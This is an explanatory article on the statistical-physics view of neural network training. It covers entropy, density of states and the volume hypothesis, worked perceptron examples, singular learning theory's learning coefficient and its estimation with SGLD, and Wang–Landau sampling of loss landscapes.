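# Entropy and density of states in neural network training: the statistical-physics view of loss landscapes

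## The physics terms needed, applied to a neural network

The statistical-physics view treats the adjustable numbers of a neural network as the coordinates of a physical system, and the error that training lowers as its energy. Physicists usually study a gas or a magnet by counting how many arrangements of its particles share a given energy, rather than following single particles, and they use the count to work out which behaviour is typical. Researchers can likewise ask what fraction of all the possible settings of a network's adjustable numbers gives a low error on the training data, and what part of that fraction also gives good answers on new data.

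The sizes of these fractions bear on the old question of why ordinary training usually produces networks that work well on unseen data. A good fit to the training data does not guarantee this, because large networks can also memorise data with random labels. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) compare two explanations in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*. The first is that the training procedure is biased towards settings that generalise. The second, the volume hypothesis, is that settings that generalise fill far more of the space of good fits than those that don't, so even an unbiased procedure would usually find one.

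### Weights, loss and test accuracy

An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the weights of their connections, adds the products and passes a simple function of the sum to the next units. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its scientific background to that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, notes that this structure closely resembles the spin models of magnetism, in which many small magnets act on one another through couplings. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters. One complete setting of the weights is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight.

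The training loss measures how far a network's answers on a set of training examples are from the known correct answers. The usual way to lower it is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly computes the slope of the loss on a small random batch of examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces that loss. Test accuracy is the share of correct answers on examples not used in training. A network with high test accuracy generalises well.

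Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, call a network overparameterised when it has more parameters than training examples. Their smallest network has 116 parameters for 40 examples. Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues (2025), in *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, call a network overparameterised when some setting of its weights minimises the loss on every training example at once. Many large foundation models, the general-purpose models behind current AI products, are not overparameterised in this second sense, because their datasets are too big to memorise. The volume hypothesis does not apply to these models, because it compares perfect fits with one another and so requires a network that has many of them.

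### Microstates, macrostates and entropy

The two vocabularies correspond as follows.

| Physics | Neural network training |
|---|---|
| Microstate: the exact state of every particle | One complete setting of the weights |
| Energy E | Training loss |
| Macrostate: all microstates that share chosen summary values | All weight settings with, say, the same training loss and test accuracy |
| Density of states g(E) | Number or volume of weight settings per unit of loss |
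| Entropy S = ln g | Logarithm of that number or volume |
| Temperature T | Strength of the noise in training |
| Boltzmann distribution | Probability of each weight setting under an idealised noisy training |
| Free energy F = E − TS | Trade-off between low loss and large volume |

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give a similar dictionary but warn that the loss is not strictly a physical energy function, since it depends on the data and can change with the training protocol. Test accuracy fits the scheme even less closely. Only the training loss corresponds to energy, and test accuracy is a second quantity that the investigator chooses to track, as one might track a magnet's magnetisation alongside its energy.

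This freedom of choice also exists in physics. A macrostate collects the microstates that look the same on a large scale. In *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics*, Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues (2019) concede that "looking the same" has no unique precise definition, but argue that the arbitrariness matters less as the number of particles grows.

When each weight can take only a few values, the density of states g(E) is the number of weight settings with loss E. When the weights are real numbers, g(E) dE is the volume of the part of weight space where the loss lies between E and E + dE. Real weights can grow without limit, so this volume is finite only under some base measure, a rule for how much each part of weight space counts. Yang and colleagues use a uniform measure on a box in which each weight lies between −2/√N and +2/√N, where N is the network's width.

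Entropy is the natural logarithm of the count or volume, S(E) = ln g(E). Physicists usually multiply the logarithm by Boltzmann's constant. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) sets that constant to 1, which makes entropy a pure number. An entropy difference of 1 then corresponds to a factor of e, about 2.72, in volume, and a difference of 100 corresponds to a factor of about 10⁴³. Many sampling methods find entropy only up to an added constant, so a measurement often gives only differences in entropy.

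### A perceptron with eight states

A perceptron is a network with a single unit. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the sum. The perceptron in this example has three weights, each +1 or −1, and three training patterns, (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). The correct output for every pattern is +1. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) defines the energy of such a perceptron as the number of patterns it gets wrong. The table lists all 2³ = 8 possible settings of the weights, and a negative sum in it is an error.

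| Weights | Sum on (1, 1, 1) | Sum on (1, 1, −1) | Sum on (1, −1, 1) | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1, +1) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (+1, +1, −1) | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| (+1, −1, +1) | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| (+1, −1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, +1, +1) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| (−1, +1, −1) | −1 | 1 | −3 | 2 |
| (−1, −1, +1) | −1 | −3 | 1 | 2 |
| (−1, −1, −1) | −3 | −1 | −1 | 3 |

The density of states is therefore g(0) = 1, g(1) = 3, g(2) = 3 and g(3) = 1. The corresponding entropies are 0, ln 3, ln 3 and 0, where ln 3 is about 1.10. An entropy of zero means that exactly one setting produces that number of errors. If no setting produced a given number of errors, that number would have g = 0 and an entropy of minus infinity.

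With P patterns, as many weight settings make k errors as make P − k. Changing the sign of every weight changes the sign of every sum, which swaps right and wrong answers. This gives E(−W) = P − E(W), so with three patterns, each setting with one error has a partner with two. Mele and colleagues note that this symmetry holds for any perceptron of this type. When they add a hidden layer, flipping the signs of one layer's weights still swaps right and wrong answers, but flipping both layers changes nothing. The symmetry disappears in networks that choose among several classes by taking the largest output.

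The pattern (1, −1, −1) can serve as a test, with the majority vote of its three inputs, −1, as the right answer. The fitting setting (+1, +1, +1) gets it right, and all three settings with one training error get it wrong. If the right answer were +1, the fitting setting would be wrong and the other three right, with no change in the weights or the training data. Whether fitting weights generalise therefore also depends on the data outside the training set, a point Pakman and colleagues raise against treating volume as a complete explanation of generalisation.

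Listing every setting soon becomes impossible as the number of weights grows. A perceptron with 100 such weights has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and Mele and colleagues calculate that a computer checking one every nanosecond would need more than 10¹³ years.

### Temperature and free energy

In physics, temperature is defined by how entropy changes with energy: 1/T = dS/dE. In the perceptron, entropy rises by ln 3 between zero errors and one, so 1/T is about 1.10 there and T is about 0.91, measured in errors. Between one error and two, entropy is flat and the temperature is infinite. Between two and three, entropy falls, so the temperature is negative. Weights in that last range do worse than guessing, so they are of no use in training.

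The same T appears when a system exchanges energy with noisy surroundings. In the long run, each microstate W then has the probability e^(−E(W)/T) / Z. This is the Boltzmann distribution, also called the Gibbs distribution. The number Z, the partition function, is the sum of the factors e^(−E/T) over all microstates and makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the perceptron,

Z = 1 + 3e^(−1/T) + 3e^(−2/T) + e^(−3/T).

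At very high temperature, all eight settings are equally probable. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the one setting without errors. A larger network may have many settings without errors, and *From Spin Glass Theory to Optimization in High Dimensions* (Zecchina and Perrupato, 2026) explains that the zero-temperature limit then spreads the probability evenly over all of them. Drawing from this distribution is the fair random draw that the volume hypothesis is about.

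To get the probability of a whole macrostate, multiply the probability of one member by the number of members:

g(E) e^(−E/T) / Z = e^(−(E − T S(E))/T) / Z.

The free energy of a macrostate is F(E) = E − T S(E), and the macrostate with the lowest F is the most probable. Lower energy and more members both reduce F, and the temperature sets how much the number of members matters relative to the energy. In the perceptron, at T = 1/ln 3 (about 0.91), the free energies for zero errors and one error are both 0, and each macrostate has probability 27/64. Below this temperature the single perfect setting is the most probable macrostate, and above it the one-error macrostate is. The one-error macrostate is then more probable because it has three members, although each of them is still less probable than the perfect setting.

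*Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) applies this picture to training by assuming a noisy procedure that leads to a Gibbs distribution of networks at temperature T. SGD is also noisy, but its noise varies with position and direction in weight space, and Huang and Deng caution that it need not lead to a Gibbs distribution.

### Two entropies, and a loss with a similar name

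Physicists and neural network researchers use the word entropy for two quantities. Boltzmann entropy, defined above, is the log-volume of a macrostate. Goldstein and colleagues stress that it is a property of an individual system, given by the logarithm of the volume of the macrostate that system is in. Gibbs entropy is a property of a probability distribution. It equals −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of microstate i, with an integral in place of the sum for continuous states. A single system has a definite microstate but no distribution of its own, so anyone who quotes a Gibbs entropy has to say where the distribution came from.

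The perceptron's one-error macrostate contains three settings, so its Boltzmann entropy is ln 3. A distribution that gives each setting probability 1/3 also has a Gibbs entropy of ln 3. But if a training method always stops at (+1, +1, −1), the distribution of its results has a Gibbs entropy of 0, while the macrostate's Boltzmann entropy is still ln 3. Goldstein and colleagues show that the two entropies agree to a good approximation for large systems in thermal equilibrium but can differ elsewhere. They argue that when the two differ, the Boltzmann entropy matches thermodynamic entropy.

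Yang, Zhang, Mele and their respective colleagues all measure log-volumes. Sadrtdinov and colleagues instead measure the entropy of the distribution of weights that SGD keeps visiting once the loss has levelled off at a fixed learning rate (the size of its steps). Their free energy, F = U − TS, looks like the formula above, but U is the average loss over that distribution and S is its Gibbs entropy. S describes how widely the visited weights are spread. A large S does not by itself mean that the surrounding macrostate is large, so a finding about one entropy does not support a claim about the other without further argument.

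Cross-entropy is a common training loss for classifiers. It is the average of −ln q over the training examples, where q is the probability the network gives to the right answer. A network that always gives the right answer a probability of one half has a cross-entropy of ln 2, about 0.69. Despite its name, cross-entropy corresponds to energy in the physics analogy rather than entropy. Zhang and colleagues use both quantities when they express the entropy of weight space as a function of training cross-entropy and test accuracy.

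### From Gardner's volume to finite networks

The idea of counting networks goes back to the physicist Elizabeth Gardner. Earlier researchers had asked how many patterns a network can store under a particular learning rule. In papers from 1987 and 1988, Gardner asked what fraction of all possible networks stores a given set of patterns. She found the maximum capacity from the point where that fraction vanishes, which is two patterns per weight for random patterns and real-valued weights of fixed overall length. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, describes how Gardner and Bernard Derrida then treated the number of errors as an energy, so that the number of networks with a given number of errors gives an entropy. In a spin glass, a magnet with disordered couplings, the couplings are fixed and the spins vary, whereas in Gardner's problem the couplings are the network's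 weights, which vary, and the patterns supply the fixed disorder.

Krauth and Mézard (1989), in *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings*, studied networks with weights of ±1, as in the eight-state example, but with the number of weights going to infinity. They used the replica method, which averages the logarithm of Z over random pattern sets by calculating with n copies of the network and then continuing the result to n = 0. An earlier replica solution by Gardner and Derrida put the capacity at 4/π, about 1.27 patterns per weight, but its entropy was already negative at that point. With a finite number of settings, a negative entropy would mean fewer than one network. Krauth and Mézard placed the capacity where the entropy reaches zero, at about 0.83 patterns per weight.

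Results of this kind assume idealised random data and, mostly, infinitely large networks. Mele and colleagues instead estimated the density of states numerically for finite networks on real images of handwritten digits, though only for training errors. Yang and colleagues added test performance as a second variable, for networks with up to about a million parameters. Pakman and colleagues have since estimated the joint density over training and test accuracy for networks with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 two-valued weights, trained on up to 600 images.

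## How the volume of good weights shrinks as the loss falls

Weights are real-valued, so finding their density of states requires integrating instead of counting. Near a minimum of the loss, the integral can often be done by hand. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. The density of states is its derivative, g = dV/dε.

### A quadratic bowl

The simplest minimum is a bowl. Measure the d weights from the minimum, along the bowl's principal axes. The excess loss is then ½(h₁w₁² + … + h_d w_d²), where the curvatures hᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The settings with excess loss at most ε fill an ellipsoid with half-width √(2ε/hᵢ) along axis i. Multiplying all the half-widths by the volume of a d-dimensional unit ball gives

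V(ε) = (2πε)^(d/2) / (Γ(d/2 + 1) √det H).

Here det H is the product of the curvatures, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. In logarithms,

ln V(ε) = (d/2) ln ε − ½ ln det H + constant.

Halving ε therefore lowers the entropy by (d/2) ln 2, or about 0.35 per weight. With a million weights, the entropy falls by about 346,600 and the volume shrinks by a factor of about 10^150,500. Doubling every curvature at fixed ε lowers the entropy by the same amount.

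With so many weights, it hardly matters whether one takes the logarithm of V or of g, because nearly all the volume has excess loss just below ε. In a million dimensions, settings with excess loss below 0.9999ε make up only about 2 × 10⁻²² of V(ε).

The blogger beren uses the bowl formula to explain why training tends to find flat (low-curvature) minima. In a model with a million weights, a bowl whose curvatures are all 1% lower than another's has about 10^2,180 times the volume. Training from a random start should then usually end in the flattest bowl, even if SGD itself is not biased toward flatness. This argument assumes that training reaches each region with probability proportional to its volume. It also needs every curvature to be positive, since a single zero makes det H zero and the formula infinite. One commenter recalled that about 90% of the Hessian eigenvalues in real models are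 zero, which beren thought far too high for transformer language models.

### Why flat places count for more

Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, define g(E) as an integral over all weight settings that picks out those with loss exactly E. The same quantity has a geometric form. The settings with loss between E and E + dE make up a thin shell along the level surface L(w) = E. The loss rises at the rate |∇L| perpendicular to this surface, so the shell's thickness at each point is dE/|∇L|. Adding up the shell over the whole surface, with dA as an element of its area, gives

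g(E) = ∫ dA / |∇L(w)|, taken over the surface L(w) = E.

A patch of surface where the gradient is ten times smaller contributes ten times as much volume. For the two-weight bowl L = w₁² + w₂², the level surface is a circle of length 2π√E, and the gradient on it is 2√E. Their ratio gives g(E) = π, so V(ε) = πε, which matches the bowl formula.

Yang, Arora and Bachmann studied a network with nine weights that learns the exclusive-or function, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The loss is the squared error averaged over the four possible input pairs. Much of weight space gives outputs close to 0 or 1, so each wrong answer adds about 0.25 to the loss and the landscape consists largely of plateaus at multiples of 0.25. The entropy they measured peaks at losses of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and is much lower on the steep slopes between the plateaus. The highest peak is near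 0.5, where two of the four answers are wrong, which can happen in six ways.

### Where the bowl formula fails

Real networks have many directions in which the loss does not change. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) list several causes in *From Global to Local*. A rectified linear unit, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, contributes the same amount to the next layer if its incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve. If all its outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.

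If k flat directions are the only complication, one can leave them out and use the bowl formula with d − k weights. But flat valleys can also cross. For example, a network might multiply its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the correct output is always 0. If the inputs have a mean square of 1, the mean squared error is L = w₁²w₂². This loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, so its minima form two lines that cross at the origin, where all the second derivatives vanish.

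In the unit square, where both weights lie between 0 and 1, the condition L ≤ ε means w₁w₂ ≤ √ε. For w₁ below √ε, every value of w₂ qualifies, which contributes an area of √ε. For larger w₁, the weight w₂ can go up to √ε/w₁. The total area is

V(ε) = √ε + ∫ (√ε/w₁) dw₁ = √ε (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)),

where the integral runs from √ε to 1. The part of the bowl w₁² + w₂² ≤ ε inside the same square is a quarter-disc of area πε/4.

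| ε | Area for w₁²w₂² | Area for w₁² + w₂² | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.33 | 0.0079 | 42 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.056 | 0.00008 | 710 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0079 | 0.0000008 | 10,000 |

The level-surface formula explains the difference. In both cases the gradient goes to zero as the loss falls. The bowl's level curve shrinks along with it, but the level curve of w₁²w₂² stays long because it runs beside both axes, so the density of states for the crossing valleys, g(E) = ln(1/E)/(4√E), grows without limit as E approaches zero.

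### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory deals with statistical models in which many weight settings can give the same function. It includes a volume law that covers bowls, valleys and crossings. For a loss that is analytic (equal to a power series around each point) on a bounded region, the volume near the minimum follows

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, a positive rational number. The whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) applies the law to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. A bowl has λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the crossing valleys have λ = ½ and m = 2. Flat directions make λ smaller than d/2.

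When the loss is a product of even powers, the exponents determine λ and m. Each factor w^(2k) gives the value 1/(2k). The smallest of these values is λ, and m is the number of factors that share it. For w₁²w₂⁴, an example from Lau and colleagues, the values are ½ and ¼, so λ = ¼ and m = 1.

Other losses first need a change of variables that turns them into products. If the change stretches volume by a factor u^h near u = 0, the contribution of u^(2k) becomes (h + 1)/(2k). For the bowl w₁² + w₂², setting w₁ = u and w₂ = uv gives a loss of u²(1 + v²) and a stretching factor of u. The contribution is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, the expected value for two weights. The mathematician Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that suitable changes of variables always exist, but finding one for a large network is usually infeasible. Exact values are known for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, and for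 some other special models. For three-layer networks with general analytic activation functions, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives only upper bounds.

If m = 1, halving ε reduces the entropy by λ ln 2 units. For a million-weight network with λ = 50,000, each halving would reduce it by about 34,700 units, a tenth of the reduction in a bowl. Lau and colleagues express the same reduction as λ bits, the extra information needed to specify a setting in the smaller region.

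They also prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates. Such a change can alter the Hessian determinant, but it multiplies the volume by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which cannot affect the exponent. This gives λ an advantage over Hessian-based measures of flatness, which can change when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are rescaled without altering the network's function.

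A low λ does not always mean a simple function, as Lau and colleagues point out in reply to a criticism by Joar Skalse. Their example is a one-weight model, w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x), with w between 0 and 1, where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The model computes f₁ at w = 1, where λ = ½, and f₂ at w = 0, where λ = 1/16. If the mean squared difference between the two functions is 1, about 56% of the interval has a loss below 10⁻⁴ when the target is the lookup table, but only 0.13% does when the target is the identity. They conjecture that real networks are less prone to this problem, because their weights act more like a program's source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions.

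Watanabe's theory uses the population loss, which is the average loss over the distribution the data come from. The volume law also holds for the training loss, but λ may differ, because a small training set can leave the loss flat in directions where more data would make it steep.

### Mean loss at low temperature

The exponent λ also determines how much a little noise raises the loss. Suppose noisy training has settled into the Boltzmann distribution near a minimum, at a low temperature T. Measure the energy E from the minimum and take m = 1, so that g(E) is proportional to E^(λ−1). The mean excess loss is

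⟨E⟩ = ∫ E^λ e^(−E/T) dE / ∫ E^(λ−1) e^(−E/T) dE = T Γ(λ + 1)/Γ(λ) = λT.

The constant c cancels, so this result does not depend on the zero point of the entropy.

In a bowl, λ = d/2 and the mean excess loss is dT/2. Each quadratic direction contributes an average energy of T/2, a result physicists call equipartition. At T = 10⁻⁶, a million-weight bowl has a mean excess loss of 0.5, while a network of the same size with λ = 50,000 has one of 0.05. For the crossing valleys, the logarithm in the volume law adds a correction that shrinks slowly as T falls. Their mean excess loss is about 0.41T at T = 10⁻⁴ and approaches 0.5T, compared with T for the two-weight bowl.

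Heat capacity is the rate at which mean energy rises with temperature, so λ is the heat capacity of the weights near a minimum. In *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, LaMont and Wiggins (2017) derived this correspondence by treating the number of data points as the inverse temperature. They found that the heat capacity is half the number of parameters for models with bowl-shaped minima. For singular models, an effective number of parameters (2λ in the notation used here) replaces the true number in this formula.

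### Estimating λ around a trained network

One can estimate λ by heating a trained network slightly and measuring how much its loss rises. The estimator that Lau and colleagues introduced is the relation ⟨E⟩ = λT solved for λ:

λ̂ = (⟨L⟩ − L(w*)) / T.

Here w* is the trained setting of the weights. To compute the average ⟨L⟩, researchers start at w* and run SGD with extra random noise added to each step. This is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), one of several possible sampling methods. A spring-like force of strength γ pulls the weights back towards w*. It must be weak enough to let the sampler explore the whole minimum, but strong enough to keep it out of neighbouring minima (*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, 2025). For n training examples, the recommended value of T in Watanabe's theory is ln n / n, or about 0.000014 for a million examples.

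Lau and colleagues applied the method to ResNet18, an image classifier, trained on the small colour images in CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) all led to lower estimates of λ and higher test accuracy. Most runs reached zero training loss, so comparing training losses could not have revealed these differences.

Estimates of λ can be checked on deep linear networks, where the exact value is known. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on such networks with up to about 100 million weights, running each sampler for 50,000 steps and discarding the first 90%. Every sampler was accurate on average at some step size, but a significant fraction of plain SGLD runs diverged at those same step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight were accurate over a wider range. In smaller networks, SGLD underestimated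 λ at the most degenerate minima, while the adaptive variants overestimated it at less degenerate ones. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates. They also caution that deep linear networks do not show every kind of degeneracy that other networks can have.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, applied the method to Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They estimated λ for models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, at checkpoints between 2,000 and 90,000 training steps. They set T to 1/30 and γ to 300, and ran four chains of 100 or 200 SGLD steps for each estimate. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on an H200 graphics processor.

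The true λ of these models is unknown, so Urdshals and colleagues compared their estimates with how coarsely one can round the weights before the loss rises by 0.5. Rounding d weights to a grid of spacing h can move a setting anywhere within a cell of volume about h^d. To keep the loss low, this cell has to fit inside the low-loss region, whose volume is about ε^λ. The number of bits needed per weight is therefore about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε), so a larger λ should require a finer grid. They found this pattern in each model, with a straight line relating the estimated λ to the critical rounding level over a wide range of checkpoints. R² was about 0.98 or more, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

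This agreement is good evidence that the estimates track a real property of the network, but weaker evidence that they equal λ. Both quantities mostly rise during training, so they could correlate across one model's checkpoints without being closely linked. The fits also leave out some checkpoints. Finally, a loss increase of 0.5 is far from the limit ε → 0 that defines λ, although other tolerances gave similar curves.

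Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge serious problems with current estimates. Some neural networks do not meet the conditions of the theorems that guarantee SGLD's convergence. The estimates also change with temperature, although in theory they should not, and the setting that theory recommends was too unstable to use. Comparisons between similar networks measured with the same settings are therefore safer than absolute values.

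A more basic difficulty is that λ is defined at a minimum, and a trained language model is probably not at a minimum of the population loss. Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, suggest that the sampler effectively responds to a coarser loss, one that leaves out rare patterns the model has not learned. The trained weights may well be close to a minimum of that loss. On this account, a colder sampler picks up rarer patterns, such as uncommon pairs of words. Chen and Murfet prove a version of this claim, but the proof only holds if the loss does not curve too sharply. For settings they had used on the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, the curvature must stay below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large language models, and the one they cite for a small image network is 150.

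### Cross-entropy has no minimum at finite weights

The volume law describes the neighbourhood of a minimum. When a network can classify all its training examples correctly, the cross-entropy loss often has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights. Take a network with one weight w and one training example, and let the probability it gives to the right answer be 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The loss is

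L(w) = ln(1 + e^(−w)).

The loss ln(1 + e^(−w)) is positive for every finite w and keeps falling as w grows. It is at most ε exactly when w ≥ −ln(e^ε − 1), which is roughly ln(1/ε) for small ε. These weights form a half-line of infinite length, however small ε is. The level-surface formula gives the same result. The slope at loss E has size 1 − e^(−E), so g(E) = 1/(1 − e^(−E)), which is about 1/E at low loss, and the integral of 1/E down to zero is infinite.

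The volume is finite only with a cut-off, such as the box that Yang, Zhang and colleagues put around the weights, or with a base measure that gives large weights little importance. The choice of cut-off affects even entropy differences. If w can be at most 10, the values with loss at most 0.01 span a length of 5.40. Halving the loss limit to 0.005 reduces the length to 4.70, an entropy drop of 0.14. If w can go up to 1,000, the lengths are 995.4 and 994.7, and the drop is only 0.0007. In both cases, halving the loss limit removes a length of about ln 2, whereas in a bowl it would divide the volume by a fixed factor.

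The same thing happens in many larger networks. In a network of rectified linear units without bias terms, multiplying all the weights by a number above 1 scales up every output score by the same factor. If the network already classifies every training example correctly, the loss then falls towards zero as the weights grow. Contradictory data can restore a minimum at finite weights. If 10% of the labels in the one-weight example are wrong, the average loss has an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum at w = ln 9, about 2.2.

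Without such a minimum, training never finishes. Under continuous gradient descent, the weight in the one-example network eventually grows like ln t, where t is the training time, and the loss falls like 1/t. Yang, Arora and Bachmann observed similar behaviour in their exclusive-or network. That network uses squared error, but its output can never be exactly 0 or 1, so it also can't reach zero loss at finite weights. In the smallest version, the loss eventually fell roughly as 1/t while the weights kept drifting.

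## How a density of states is estimated

For most networks no formula gives the density of states, g(E), so researchers estimate it by sampling. The most direct approach is to draw weight settings at random and plot a histogram of their losses. With enough draws the histogram takes the shape of g(E), but random draws hardly ever produce low losses.

A perceptron with 100 two-valued weights has 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible settings. A randomly drawn setting classifies 50 random patterns with random labels correctly with probability 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. At one draw per nanosecond, random sampling would find a perfect setting about once every 13 days. With 1,000 weights and 500 patterns, the probability is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹, and no computer would ever find a perfect setting this way.

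### Wang–Landau sampling

In 2001 Fugao Wang and David Landau published a method for sampling rare energies as often as common ones. Suppose g(E) were already known, and a random walk visited each setting with probability proportional to 1/g(E). There are g(E) settings at energy E, so their combined probability would be proportional to g(E) × 1/g(E) = 1, the same for every energy. In the 100-weight perceptron, which can make between 0 and 50 errors, such a walk would spend about 2% of its time at zero errors.

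Since g(E) is not known, the method starts from a flat guess and corrects it during the walk. Mele and colleagues store the entropy S = ln g, because g itself is too large a number, and proceed as follows:

1. Set S(E) = 0 and the visit count H(E) = 0 for every energy, and set the correction F to 1.
2. From the current setting, with energy E, propose a new setting by flipping some of the weights, and compute its energy E′.
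3. Move to the new setting with probability min(1, g(E)/g(E′)), which equals min(1, e^(S(E) − S(E′))).
4. Add F to S, and 1 to H, at the energy where the walk now is. If it did not move, this is the old energy.
5. When the counts in H are nearly equal, halve F, set H back to zero and continue.
6. Stop when F is very small.

The additions in step 4 drive the walk away from energies it has already visited often. Once S has the right shape, the walk visits all energies equally often, so further additions raise the whole curve without changing its shape. The method therefore gives S only up to a constant. Mele and colleagues fix the constant by requiring the total count to equal the known number of settings.

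A typical flatness test requires the least visited energy to have at least 80% of the average number of visits. Pakman and colleagues stop after 17 halvings, when F has fallen to 2⁻¹⁷, or about 0.000008.

As an example, the table shows seven steps of a walk for the perceptron with three weights and eight settings. The walk starts at (+1, +1, −1) and proposes one flip at a time, with F = 1. The true entropies for 0, 1, 2 and 3 errors are 0, 1.10, 1.10 and 0.

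| Step | Proposed move | Errors | Probability of moving | S for 0, 1, 2, 3 errors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (+1, +1, −1) to (+1, +1, +1) | 1 to 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | (+1, +1, +1) to (+1, −1, +1) | 0 to 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 3 | (+1, −1, +1) to (−1, −1, +1) | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | (−1, −1, +1) to (−1, +1, +1) | 2 to 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 2, 0 |
| 5 | (−1, +1, +1) to (−1, +1, −1) | 2 to 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 3, 0 |
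| 6 | (−1, +1, −1) to (−1, −1, −1) | 2 to 3 | 1 | 1, 1, 3, 1 |
| 7 | (−1, −1, −1) to (−1, +1, −1) | 3 to 2 | 0.14 | 1, 1, 3, 2 |

By the seventh step, the estimate for two errors is 2 units above the estimate for three, so the walk accepts a move from three errors to two with probability e⁻², about 0.14. In this example it rejects the move, and the estimate for three errors goes up instead. The estimates are still poor, because a single addition of 1 is almost as large as the whole range of true entropies. Later rounds refine them with smaller additions. With the exact entropies, the walk would spend a quarter of its time at the one perfect setting, which random draws would hit one time in eight.

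If F shrinks too early, the estimate can keep an error that later corrections are too small to remove. At F = 2⁻¹⁷, raising S by 1 at some energy takes about 131,000 visits. A common remedy is to reduce F in proportion to 1/t, where t is the running time. The sum of 1/t grows without limit, so later corrections can in principle correct any earlier error. Yang, Zhang and colleagues used this kind of schedule for their smallest networks. They set F to 5/(i + 10) in stage i and ran 10,000 stages of 3.2 million steps, or 32 billion steps, for each dataset.

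Wang–Landau sampling can count things other than weight settings. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (2026) uses the 1/t version to count the choices of which neurons to keep in a simplified description of a network. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (2023) holds the weights fixed and counts the inputs that produce each output value. *Ising models of deep neural networks* (2022) turns a trained network into a spin model and counts the states of the spins. All three papers use the term "density of states" for their results, but none measures volume in weight space.

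### Moving all the weights at once

Changing one weight at a time is slow in a large network because the sampler has to run the whole network after each change. Each run takes time proportional to the number of weights n, so updating every weight once takes time proportional to n². Computing the gradient also takes time proportional to n, but it gives a direction for every weight at once.

For this reason Yang, Zhang and colleagues switched to Wang–Landau molecular dynamics for their larger networks. The weights move like particles under a force that comes from the running entropy estimate. Let x be the logarithm of the training loss and A the test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give the acceleration of weight wᵢ as

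d²wᵢ/dt² = −(∂S/∂x)(∂x/∂wᵢ) − (∂S/∂A)(∂A/∂wᵢ).

This is Newton's law for particles of mass 1 whose potential energy is S. Small random kicks and friction keep the particles at temperature 1, so each setting has a probability proportional to e^(−S). When S is the true entropy, this is the same 1/g weighting as in the step-by-step version, and the network visits all values of loss and accuracy equally often.

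The force cancels the sampler's tendency to drift toward high loss, where the volume is larger. In a quadratic bowl with d weights, entropy rises by d/2 for each unit of x, so the force has to be d/2 times the gradient of x, or 500,000 times for a million weights. The sampler estimates this factor gradually by adding a narrow Gaussian bump to S at its current position after each step. The bumps first grow to a maximum size and then shrink as 1/t.

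Test accuracy changes in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Yang, Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smoothed accuracy. For each test example, let the margin δ be the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. They count the example as 1/(1 + e^(−5δ)), instead of 1 for δ > 0 and 0 otherwise. A margin of 1 then counts as 0.993, 0.1 as 0.62 and −0.1 as 0.38.

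The approximation is poor when the margins are small. A network that misclassifies every image by a margin of 0.1 has a smoothed accuracy of 38% instead of 0%. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found errors of up to 30 percentage points in the first 10 million steps, and less than 1.5 points after that. They argue that the early errors don't affect the final result, since the method can recover from a wrong entropy estimate. This argument is reasonable if the corrections to the estimate stay large enough for long enough afterwards.

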